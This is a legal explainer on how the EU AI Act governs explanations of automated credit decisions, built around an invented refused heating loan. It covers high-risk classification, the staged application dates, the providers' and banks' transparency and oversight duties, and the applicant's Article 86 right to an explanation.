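# Explaining automated decisions under the EU AI Act, and defending the explanation in an audit or dispute

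## Automated decisions and the structure of the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for a limited group of "high-risk" systems, and sets light rules or none for most others. Many high-risk systems help organisations make decisions about individuals. Employers use them to sort job applications, public offices to check who qualifies for a benefit, and banks to judge who is likely to repay a loan.

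A person who loses out in such a decision often wants to know why. The organisation that relied on the system needs to understand what its results mean, and supervisory authorities need to check whether the system and its use are lawful. The Act addresses each of these needs in different articles, which bind different parties.

### A refused loan

In an invented case, a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. A woman applies to the bank for a consumer loan of €12,000 over four years to replace the heating in her flat. Her file shows that she earns €2,100 a month net, pays €640 a month on existing debts, has been in her current job for fourteen months, and has made two late payments in the past two years. The system gives her a score of 584 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, where a higher score means a better prospect of repayment. The bank's policy is to recommend refusal below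 620. A loan officer reads the file, sees no reason to depart from the recommendation, and refuses the loan.

The *model* is the mathematical function at the core of the system, which the software company fitted to records of past loans. The facts about the applicant and the loan are its *inputs*, and the score is its *output*. If x stands for the inputs and f for the model, the score is s = f(x) = 584. The bank chose the *threshold*, t = 620, and the recommendation to refuse follows from s < t. The *decision* is what the bank does in the end, here the refusal.

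The inputs and the model fully determine the system's output, a score of 584, but the decision to refuse the loan also depended on the bank's threshold and the officer's agreement. A bank with a threshold of 570 could have got the same score from the same system and approved the loan. Even an accurate explanation of the score is therefore only part of an explanation of the refusal.

Under the Act, the software company is the *provider*, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and the applicant is the *affected person*. These roles depend on what each party does, so they can change. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25(1), a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially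 modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would change a system's purpose in this way if it bought a tool for sorting customers into marketing groups and then used it to approve loans.

Such a bank would need information that only the original developer holds. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus) amended the Act in July 2026 and sets out what the developer must share. Where relevant, this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The duty does not apply if the developer had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

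### How a system becomes high-risk

Software must first meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which requires it to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Recital 12 of the Act leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a bank's managers wrote a rule to refuse everyone with more than three missed payments, a program applying it would probably fall outside the Act. The Act does cover the model in the loan example, which was fitted to past data.

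Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Point 5(b) of that annex covers credit scoring, defined as systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score.

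The fullest official reading of these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the guidelines were originally due on 2 February. The final version does not appear to be out. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not list it among the topics of the 18 November meeting of the board, where member states coordinate on the Act. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, writes that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

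The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A disclaimer does not help a provider whose marketing contradicts it. For example, if the terms of service exclude credit scoring but the product examples promote it, the European Commission would still treat the system as high-risk.

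In the draft, the European Commission states that human involvement does not affect classification under Article 6(2), because it cannot change the system's purpose. A bank therefore cannot take its scoring system out of the high-risk class by requiring a loan officer to sign every refusal. The system is also high-risk when the organisation that runs it does not decide on the loan, as when a credit agency produces the score and sells it to a lender. In that arrangement the agency is the deployer, and the lender that refuses the applicant may have little more than the score.

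The draft is easier to challenge on which loans point 5(b) covers. Because the heading refers to "essential" services, the European Commission includes ordinary loans and credit, mortgages, overdrafts and credit-card limits, but excludes premium credit cards, margin trading and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans". The wording of point 5(b) contains no such distinction, so a provider that relies on the exclusion is relying on a non-binding draft. The provider must also be able to show the authority that its system serves only non-essential lending, which will rarely be possible for a general consumer-loan system. The heating loan is clearly covered by point 5(b).

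The Commission reads point 5(b) as excluding several related systems. A system that only sets interest rates is excluded, even if it uses data from a creditworthiness assessment, but one that combines assessment and pricing is covered. Systems that assess only companies are excluded, even when the owner personally backs the company's loan. Systems that handle complaints after a refusal are also excluded, and so are not high-risk under that point, as long as they do not reassess the applicant's creditworthiness.

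### The fraud exception and the Article 6(3) exemption

Point 5(b) exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission would require fraud detection to be the main intended use, as with a tool that looks for forged identity cards or altered bank statements. Such a tool stays outside point 5(b) even if its output is later used in the credit assessment. This leaves a gap in applicants' protection. If the bank had rejected the woman because a fraud tool wrongly flagged her payslip, the tool would not have been a high-risk system.

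It is unclear how far the gap extends, because elsewhere in the draft the Commission treats linked AI systems as a single system where their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A fraud tool that the bank buys and runs separately probably still falls under the exception. The case for the exception is much weaker for a fraud module inside the scoring product whose result goes straight into the score.

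Article 6(3) contains a wider exemption, open to all the uses in Annex III. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if at least one of four conditions holds:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned payslips into structured data or finding duplicate applications;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a letter that an officer has drafted;
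- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The bank's scoring system meets none of these. In the European Commission's view, giving a score or ranking to data goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is more than preparation. The exemption is also unavailable to systems that profile natural persons. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. It is hard to see how a system could score an individual's creditworthiness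 without doing that. In lending, the exemption is therefore useful only for supporting tools. A provider cannot qualify by splitting one scoring system into several harmless-looking modules, since the Commission would assess the combination.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document the assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Annex VIII originally required the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, but the AI Omnibus deleted that item. A bank checking the register can still see which condition the provider invoked, while the reasoning is now in the provider's own file. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act, can demand that file and impose penalties if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the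 requirements.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers.

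| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for AI in products regulated under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

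Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Providers preparing for December 2027 therefore have little guidance beyond the Act's general wording.

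Other guidance is also unfinished. The amending articles of the AI Omnibus set an August 2027 deadline for guidance on how the Act fits with product-safety law, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives that date for the classification guidelines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including banks that use credit-scoring systems, to carry out this assessment before first use.

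Article 111(2) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when Chapter III begins to apply. As reworded by the AI Omnibus, it applies the Act to the operators of these systems "only if, as from that date", the systems undergo significant changes in their designs. The bans on prohibited practices apply regardless. For credit scoring, the relevant date is 2 December 2027. (The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026, the cut-off in the original text.) If a bank put its credit-scoring system into service in March 2026 and nobody significantly changes the design after the 2027 cut-off, the high-risk requirements will not apply to it, however long the bank uses it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' designs don't change.

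Recital 177 of the Act equates a "significant change" in substance with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An old credit-scoring system never went through that assessment, so there is no record of planned changes against which to compare a new one. Lenders refit their models regularly as the economy and their customers change. Refitting the same model to newer data looks like maintenance, while adding a new source of data, such as the applicant's card transactions, looks more like a change of design. The Act draws no clear line between these cases, so a bank that wants to rely on Article 111(2) would do well to record every change from December 2027 onwards.

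### Three audiences for an explanation

Once the high-risk rules apply, the refused loan creates three different demands for an explanation. One comes from the loan officer, who has to know what a score of 584 means, how reliable it is for an applicant like this one, and when to disregard it. Articles 13 and 14 address this need by requiring the provider to supply usable information and to design the system for human oversight. The bank, as deployer, holds this entitlement, which concerns the system in general more than any one applicant.

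The market surveillance authority, which for a bank's lending systems will normally be the national financial supervisor under Article 74(6), checks whether the system meets the legal requirements across all applicants. To do this, it can demand technical documentation, which under Article 11(1) must present the necessary information "in a clear and comprehensive form". Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body looking into discriminatory lending, can also obtain documents where their mandate requires it. Under the AI Omnibus, their requests go through the market surveillance authority.

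The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and whether she has grounds to object. Her entitlement is the narrowest of the three. Under Article 86, she can ask the bank, but not the software company, to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right has its own conditions and date of application. The Act gives her no right to the technical documentation, so what she can learn depends in practice on what the software company told the bank and what the bank recorded when it refused the loan.

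## Transparency towards the organisation that uses the system

The software company and the bank both have duties that serve the loan officer. Articles 13 and 14 bind the software company, while Article 26 requires the bank to follow the company's instructions for use and put a capable person in charge. The European Union left the wording of all three articles unchanged when it adopted the AI Omnibus.

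### Article 13 and the instructions for use

The European Commission's online AI Act Explorer gives the current wording on its page *Article 13*. Paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to be designed to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it ...". To be sufficient, the type and degree of transparency must suit the obligations that providers and deployers have under Section 3 of Chapter III. For the bank, those are mainly the duties in Article 26. The applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so Article 13(1) does not expressly require enough transparency for the bank to answer her.

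Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. A manual that only the software company's data scientists can follow would not meet this standard. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents. Its point (b), on the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, has seven items.

| Item in 13(3)(b) | What the instructions must give | Possible entry for a credit-scoring system |
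|---|---|---|
| (i) | Intended purpose | Scoring consumers who apply for instalment loans |
| (ii) | Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | How well the score separated good borrowers from bad ones, with a warning about recessions |
| (iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Use on recent immigrants, whose short credit histories lower their scores |
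| (iv) | "Where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output | A screen that lists the inputs that lowered a score most |
| (v) | "When appropriate", performance for particular persons or groups | Error rates for applicants under 25 |
| (vi) | "When appropriate", input specifications or other relevant information about the data sets | Income must be monthly and net of tax |
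| (vii) | "Where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output | The share of past borrowers in each score band who defaulted |

Items (iv) and (vii) look alike but require different information. Suppose that 12 of every 100 past borrowers with scores between 580 and 590 defaulted. That figure belongs under item (vii) because the officer can use it to interpret a score of 584. It does not explain why this applicant scored 584 when someone else with the same income scored 650. If the system can supply such reasons, the provider must describe that capability under item (iv).

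Point (d) of the same paragraph requires a description of the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A screen listing the most harmful inputs would therefore also belong under this point. The remaining points cover the provider's contact details, system changes the provider planned in advance, maintenance and computing needs, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

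### What the person in charge must be able to do

Article 13 is addressed to the needs of an organisation, while Article 14 concerns the people in it who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that these people can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
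- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The provider may build the necessary measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the bank's case, a button for approving a loan against the recommendation would be a built-in measure. A rule that a second officer reviews every score within 40 points of the threshold would be a measure for the bank to carry out. The heating loan's score of 584 is 36 points below the threshold of 620, so a second officer would have reviewed it.

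An override button is of little use to someone who can't interpret a score well enough to have grounds for thinking it wrong. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, read Article 14 as requiring the person who operates a system to understand how its inputs and output are relevant to the task. They studied a hospital tool that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, and object that the Act regulates providers and deployers in detail but rarely mentions the clinicians who use such a tool. A loan officer is in the same position, and benefits from the information required by Article 13 only if the bank passes it on.

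### The bank's matching duties

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in line with the instructions. This makes the software company's manual binding on the bank in practice. If the manual instructs lenders to check pay records by hand whenever an applicant has spent less than two years in a job, the bank must do so for the heating loan, because the applicant has been in her job for fourteen months.

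Paragraph 2 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who needs a manager's permission to depart from a recommendation does not have that authority. The bank could give it to the officer or make the manager the overseer, in which case the manager needs the training. Paragraph 3 leaves the bank free to organise this. The duty in paragraph 2 is stricter than the general one in Article 4. Since the AI Omnibus rewrote Article 4, employers must support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

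The Act treats banks as fulfilling the separate duty to monitor the system if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law. No similar rule applies to paragraphs 1 and 2, so a bank cannot substitute its existing risk controls for a competent overseer.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

The Act does not define "transparency", "interpret" or "explain". It uses "transparency" broadly, to cover documentation, disclosed capabilities and anything else that lets deployers make sense of an output. Articles 13 and 14 use "interpret" for what people do with an output, and use "explain" only once, in Article 13(3)(b)(iv).

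Computer scientists use these terms differently. Hummel and colleagues observe that much of the technical literature treats the three as interchangeable. When researchers separate them, *interpretable* usually describes a model simple enough for a person to follow directly. *Explainability* is the degree to which a person can understand the reasons behind a system's decisions, and *explainable AI* (XAI) is the set of methods for producing that understanding. Buttaboni and Floridi, whose 2026 taxonomy Hummel and colleagues summarise, add traceability and treat all four as layers that depend on one another.

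The text of the AI Act does not support a requirement that models be simple, though a lawyer who reads "interpret" in Article 13(1) as computer scientists use the word will conclude that there is one. A bank can interpret the output of a very complicated model, in the Act's sense, if it knows what the number stands for and when it is unreliable. It is less clear whether the bank must also be able to find out why a particular applicant got a particular number.

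### Whether the Act requires explanation methods

Panigutti and colleagues argued in 2023, while the Act was still a draft, that it neither required XAI methods nor banned opaque models. They illustrated this with an exam-proctoring system that had no explanation tools. Nannini's 2024 paper *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* described the nearly final text as obliging providers to "ensure explanations of system operations and individual outputs", especially in high-risk uses. Both positions have support in the wording.

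The case for a requirement starts with the structure of Article 13. Paragraph 1 governs how the provider designs the system, and paragraph 2 separately requires instructions. If good instructions were always enough, paragraph 1 would add very little. Point (d) of paragraph 3 also refers to technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, without the words "where applicable", which suggests that every system should have some. Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to reject an output "in any particular situation", and average error rates do not show whether the system is wrong about a particular applicant. Recital 27 also supports this reading, since it describes transparency as allowing appropriate traceability and explainability, although a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

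However, no article names an explanation method, though the legislators were specific when they wanted a particular safeguard. Article 14(5), for instance, requires two competent people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. For interpretation, Article 14(4)(c) mentions only "the interpretation tools and methods available", and only as an example. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) requires the provider to describe explanatory capabilities where they exist, but does not require it to build them.

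The words "where applicable" limit the provider's duty less than they seem to, however. They also qualify item (vii), the information that deployers need to interpret outputs, yet Article 13(1) requires every high-risk system to be interpretable in that sense. Since interpretation cannot be optional, the phrase more plausibly means that a provider can leave the item out if deployers can understand the output without further information.

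A requirement also faces a practical objection. Nannini reports that Panigutti and colleagues found that explanation methods lacked robustness and stability, that there was no standard way to evaluate them, and that they could make people rely more heavily on a system's suggestions. If the last point holds for loan officers, adding an explanation screen could work against Article 14(4)(b), which is meant to counter automation bias. These findings are a reason to choose and test a method carefully, but they do not show that officers can do without any information about individual cases.

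More recent work mostly treats explanation methods as useful for compliance, but not as required or sufficient. Hummel and colleagues think well-designed methods could play a crucial role but cannot fulfil all the Act's obligations, which also call for risk management and legal assessment. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, matches such methods to Article 13(1), 13(3)(b)(iv) and (vii), and 13(3)(d), and presents them as practices that can help providers comply.

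*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation, setting out which conclusions readers can draw from it. In one example, a simple model trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks and applying again. The card adds that this advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, which few people would guess. Günther and colleagues wrote this card for loan applicants, but a bank needs the same kind of warning. A provider that ships an explanation tool without such a warning will struggle to call its instructions "complete, correct and clear". Including SHAP, a popular method that gives each input a share of the score, would not be enough to show that the instructions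 meet that standard.

On balance, the text supports a duty to achieve a result, by whatever technique the provider chooses. The person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its outputs and recognise when to reject one. What this requires depends on the use, because the standard in Article 14 is what is "appropriate and proportionate". In lending to individuals, where each output concerns one person and a refusal can do real harm, it probably requires some information about the individual case. No court or authority has yet had to decide the point, since the articles do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

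### A documented neural network and an undocumented scorecard

Suppose the bank's system is a neural network, a model with so many fitted parameters that nobody can follow its calculations by hand. It performs well in tests, and its instructions are thorough, giving default rates for every score band, error rates by age group and a list of situations in which the score is unreliable. But the system does not explain individual scores.

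The software company has a good defence on Article 13. The instructions cover everything in the table except item (iv), and the system has no capability to describe under that item. The officer knows that 584 corresponds to a default rate of 12 in 100 and that the system makes more mistakes with people who are new in their jobs.

Article 14 is harder to satisfy. If a data-transfer error turned the applicant's two late payments into twelve, a list of the inputs that lowered her score most would probably put late payments at the top. The officer, who has the correct number in the file, might then notice that something was wrong. Without such a list, 584 would look like any other score. The software company could fix this problem without any explanation method, by displaying the inputs as the system received them. But that would not help if the data were correct and the network had learned a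 bad pattern, such as marking down everyone who borrows for home repairs. Detecting such a pattern takes either an account of individual outputs or systematic testing by someone other than the officer. A provider that offers neither would have to rely heavily on the word "proportionate" in Article 14 to argue that it complies.

Now suppose the system is a scorecard, a table of points that the software company fitted to past loans. Everyone starts with 700. The applicant loses 60 points for two late payments, 40 for her short time in the job and 16 for her existing debts:

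700 − 60 − 40 − 16 = 584

The officer can reproduce the score by hand, but the two-page instructions don't cover accuracy, default rates, weak spots or oversight. The officer knows exactly why the applicant has 584 points, but doesn't know what risk that score represents or whether anyone tested the table on people like the applicant.

The software company that provides the scorecard is more clearly in breach than the provider of the network. Article 13(3) sets out the minimum that the instructions must contain, and the Act has no exception for simple models. If the scorecard's points come from past data, it counts as an AI system, and its provider must give the same information as any other. The company's defect is easier to repair, though, because it has to test the scorecard and write up the results, whereas the provider of the network may have to change the product.

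### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity without an outside body, so the software company makes the first judgement on these questions. A harmonised standard would give it more guidance than the Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent". European standards bodies write these standards, which become useful as legal protection in stages, at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews a published standard against the Act and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal.

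Providers that follow the standard get a *presumption of conformity* only then, which means that an authority that doubts their compliance has to show why. Following a standard remains voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in another way. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked for an annex in each standard that matches its clauses to the Act and lists any relevant requirements left uncovered. Article 26, which sets out the bank's own duties, is not among the ten subjects in the request, so the bank will get no such presumption for those duties.

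The request calls for standards on transparency and on human oversight that cover every element of Articles 13 and 14. After deadlines were missed earlier in 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that October, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final formal vote if its public enquiry went well. The bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

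By then only the quality-management standard, covered in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), had completed the whole process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, once the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with Articles 13 or 14.

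Those two articles fall under a separate series, EN 18229, whose structure was still changing in 2026. In March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, titled Part 3 "Transparency and human oversight". By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, both under development.

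According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents follows Article 14(4) closely. It lists clauses on testing for automation bias, support and training material for the people who interpret outputs, and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output. Other clauses cover reviewing outputs afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. A provider could start planning from these headings, but they do not show whether support for interpretation has to include reasons for each score.

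Part 2's progress is harder to judge. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says that Part 2 covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency for providers in any sector, but gives no dates. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the rules begin to apply to credit scoring.

Part 2 could settle much of the dispute over explanation methods in practice. If it requires information about individual outputs, most providers will supply it to obtain the presumption of conformity. If it does not, the company with the well-documented neural network could follow the standard, and the authority would have to argue that Article 13 requires more. The European Commission's instructions to the drafters could support either outcome. The drafters must cover all of Article 13, including item (iv), but they must also reflect the state of the art,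 which the request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. Because the reliability of explanation methods is in doubt, they could reasonably decline to prescribe one. The Court of Justice could still interpret Article 13 more strictly than the standard does.

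## The affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86

While Articles 13, 14 and 26 serve the loan officer, Article 86 entitles affected people, such as the applicant, to an explanation of certain decisions from the organisation that made them. The European Commission's original proposal for the Act did not include this right. The European Parliament added it during the negotiations, and the final text is narrower than Parliament's version. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's consumer protection ministry, points out that this is the only right in the Act that a person can enforce directly against a deployer.

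### The conditions, tested on the loan

Under the current wording, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has the right if:

- a deployer took a decision about that person;
- the deployer took it "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system;
- the system falls under Annex III, but not under point 2 of that annex;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
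- the person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

**The deployer must have made the decision.** The bank meets this condition because it runs the scoring system under its own authority and refused the loan. If a lender instead buys the score from a credit agency, the agency is the deployer but the lender makes the decision. Read literally, Article 86 would then give the applicant no right to an explanation from either of them.

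Hospes and colleagues think she could probably ask the agency for an explanation, because a score can itself be a decision that prepares the final one. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR this way in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, for cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, also applies *SCHUFA* to Article 86, but warns that the lender may not know how the agency's algorithm works. One objection is that the text of Article 86 separates the output from the decision that someone bases on it, and the agency's score is the output. Until a court settles the point, an applicant is better off writing to both companies, since the lender can explain its threshold and the agency can explain the score. If she does not know which agency supplied the score, she can find out through a GDPR access request.

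The right to an explanation applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a loan officer signs every refusal at the bank. Nizioł concludes, as do Hospes and colleagues, that Article 86 covers decisions that people take with the help of a system's output. Commentators disagree about how much the output must have mattered. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it, so the legal commentators Feiler and Forgó doubt that the right covers decisions that a system only helped to prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot narrow an article. They consider it enough that the output was relevant and played more than a subordinate role.

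The decision on the heating loan passes either test, since the officer saw no reason to depart from the recommendation. The result would be different if the officer had found a forged payslip and would have refused at any score, or if the applicant had scored 640 and the officer had refused because her employer was about to close. In both cases the officer would not have relied on the score, though the applicant could not know that unless the bank told her.

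Article 86 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. Credit scoring is included under point 5(b), but an applicant wrongly flagged by a separate fraud tool cannot use Article 86. High-risk products under Annex I are also excluded, so a patient cannot use it when a doctor rules out an operation on the basis of an AI diagnostic device. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article by Kelder, warns that if a provider decides its system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption, the people affected lose the right and are badly placed to show that the provider was wrong.

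**Legal or similarly significant effect.** A legal effect creates, changes or ends someone's legal position. Refusing a loan leaves the applicant's legal position as it was, so it fits better under "similarly significantly affects". The GDPR uses almost the same phrase, and its recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Hospes and colleagues read recital 171 of the AI Act as limiting the right to negative effects, but advise deployers to answer requests when in doubt. If the bank had approved only €8,000 of the €12,000 needed for a heating system, the applicant would still have good reason to call the effect negative.

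**The person must consider the impact adverse.** This condition is the hardest for borrowers to meet, because a refused loan is mainly a financial setback. Hospes and colleagues report that commentators disagree on whether a purely financial disadvantage counts. Those who think it can count argue that a serious financial loss may infringe fundamental rights, and recital 5 of the Act mentions economic harm. The words "that they consider" help the applicant. Nizioł takes them to mean that the test is the affected person's own assessment, and concludes that the right could cover almost every decision made with a high-risk system.

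That may go slightly too far, since a court could still ask whether the complaint relates to health, safety or a fundamental right. But it could hardly demand proof, because an applicant who suspects that the model gives women lower scores cannot show this before she has seen the explanation. The woman in the example could also cite her health, because she wanted the money to heat her home.

Commentators also disagree on whether companies have the right, because Article 86 refers to "any affected person" rather than "any affected natural person". Nizioł includes companies, and Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to assume that a court would include them. The question matters little for lending at present, because point 5(b) covers only the scoring of natural persons.

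### What the bank must explain

If the conditions are met, the bank owes the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements".

The system's role is fairly easy to describe. According to Hospes and colleagues, the deployer should state at what stage it used the system, for what purpose, and how far the output determined the result. It should also explain how much freedom its staff had to depart from the output and how they used that freedom in the particular case. A general assurance that staff review all recommendations would not explain how they used it in that case.

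The Act does not define the main elements of a decision. Parliament's version would have required an explanation of the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. The final text replaced "parameters" with "elements" and dropped the input data. Hospes and colleagues discuss comments on the final text by Hacker, who infers that deployers do not generally have to show which inputs had the most influence, unless those inputs count as main elements. Hospes and colleagues think they normally do count, because under recital 171 the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. For example, a person cannot dispute a wrongly recorded late payment if she does not know that it lowered her credit score.

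For credit scoring, Hospes and colleagues have the better argument. When a bank refuses a loan because the score is too low, whatever lowered the score is the main reason for the refusal. The argument weakens as the loan officer's own judgement carries more weight, since the main elements of the decision may then lie outside the model. They also recommend describing the consequences of the decision, an item they take from the GDPR, and giving a rough account of how the algorithm works, but these suggestions have less support in the text. They do not think deployers generally have to disclose the whole algorithm. Nizioł proposes basing the explanation on the format of Polish administrative decisions, which state their legal basis, outcome, and factual and legal reasons. That would suit a benefits office better than a bank, which needs no statutory ground for declining to lend.

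Other scholars expect much less. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act’s Right to Explanation*, Simona Demková imagines a border officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system. She thinks it would most likely be enough for the officer to mention the search, the refusal and a manual check of the output. The bank's equivalent would be a letter like this:

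> We assessed your application with the help of an automated scoring system. An employee checked the result. Unfortunately, your application did not meet our lending criteria.

The letter mentions a system, a check and a result. The applicant cannot tell from it which facts counted against her, whether they were correct, or whether the employee could have decided differently. It is hard to call such an explanation "meaningful" if recital 171 carries any weight. If the bank uses the simple scorecard from the previous section, it could write this instead:

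> We refused your application for a €12,000 loan because your credit score was 584 and we normally lend only to applicants who score at least 620. We calculated the score with a system we bought from another company. A loan officer then read your file and was free to approve the loan despite the score, but found no reason to do so. Three facts lowered your score: two late payments in the past two years (60 points), the fourteen months you have spent in your current job (40 points) and your existing debt payments of €640 a month (16 points). Without the late payments, your score would have been 644. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you would like another officer to look at your application, you can write to the address below. You can also complain to the financial supervisor.

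The letter's first paragraph explains the role of the system, and the second gives the main elements of the decision. The threshold belongs in the letter because the applicant asked about the refusal, which the score alone does not explain. The last paragraph probably goes beyond what Article 86 requires, although Hospes and colleagues recommend naming a contact for human review. A bank that does not want to reveal the points could list the three facts in order of importance. If the bank used the neural network, it would need an explanation method to produce this list, and the letter would be only as reliable as that method.

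The Act sets no deadline for answering a request and has no rules on the form or cost of the answer. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's rules, which require an answer within one month, with up to two more for complex requests, in plain language and normally free of charge. They also advise deployers to reply to people who turn out not to have the right and explain why they don't.

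### The duty to tell people that a system is used

A person who does not know that a bank used a scoring system has no reason to ask about it. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used on them. This duty is wider than Article 86 because it applies without a request and also covers applicants who get their loan.

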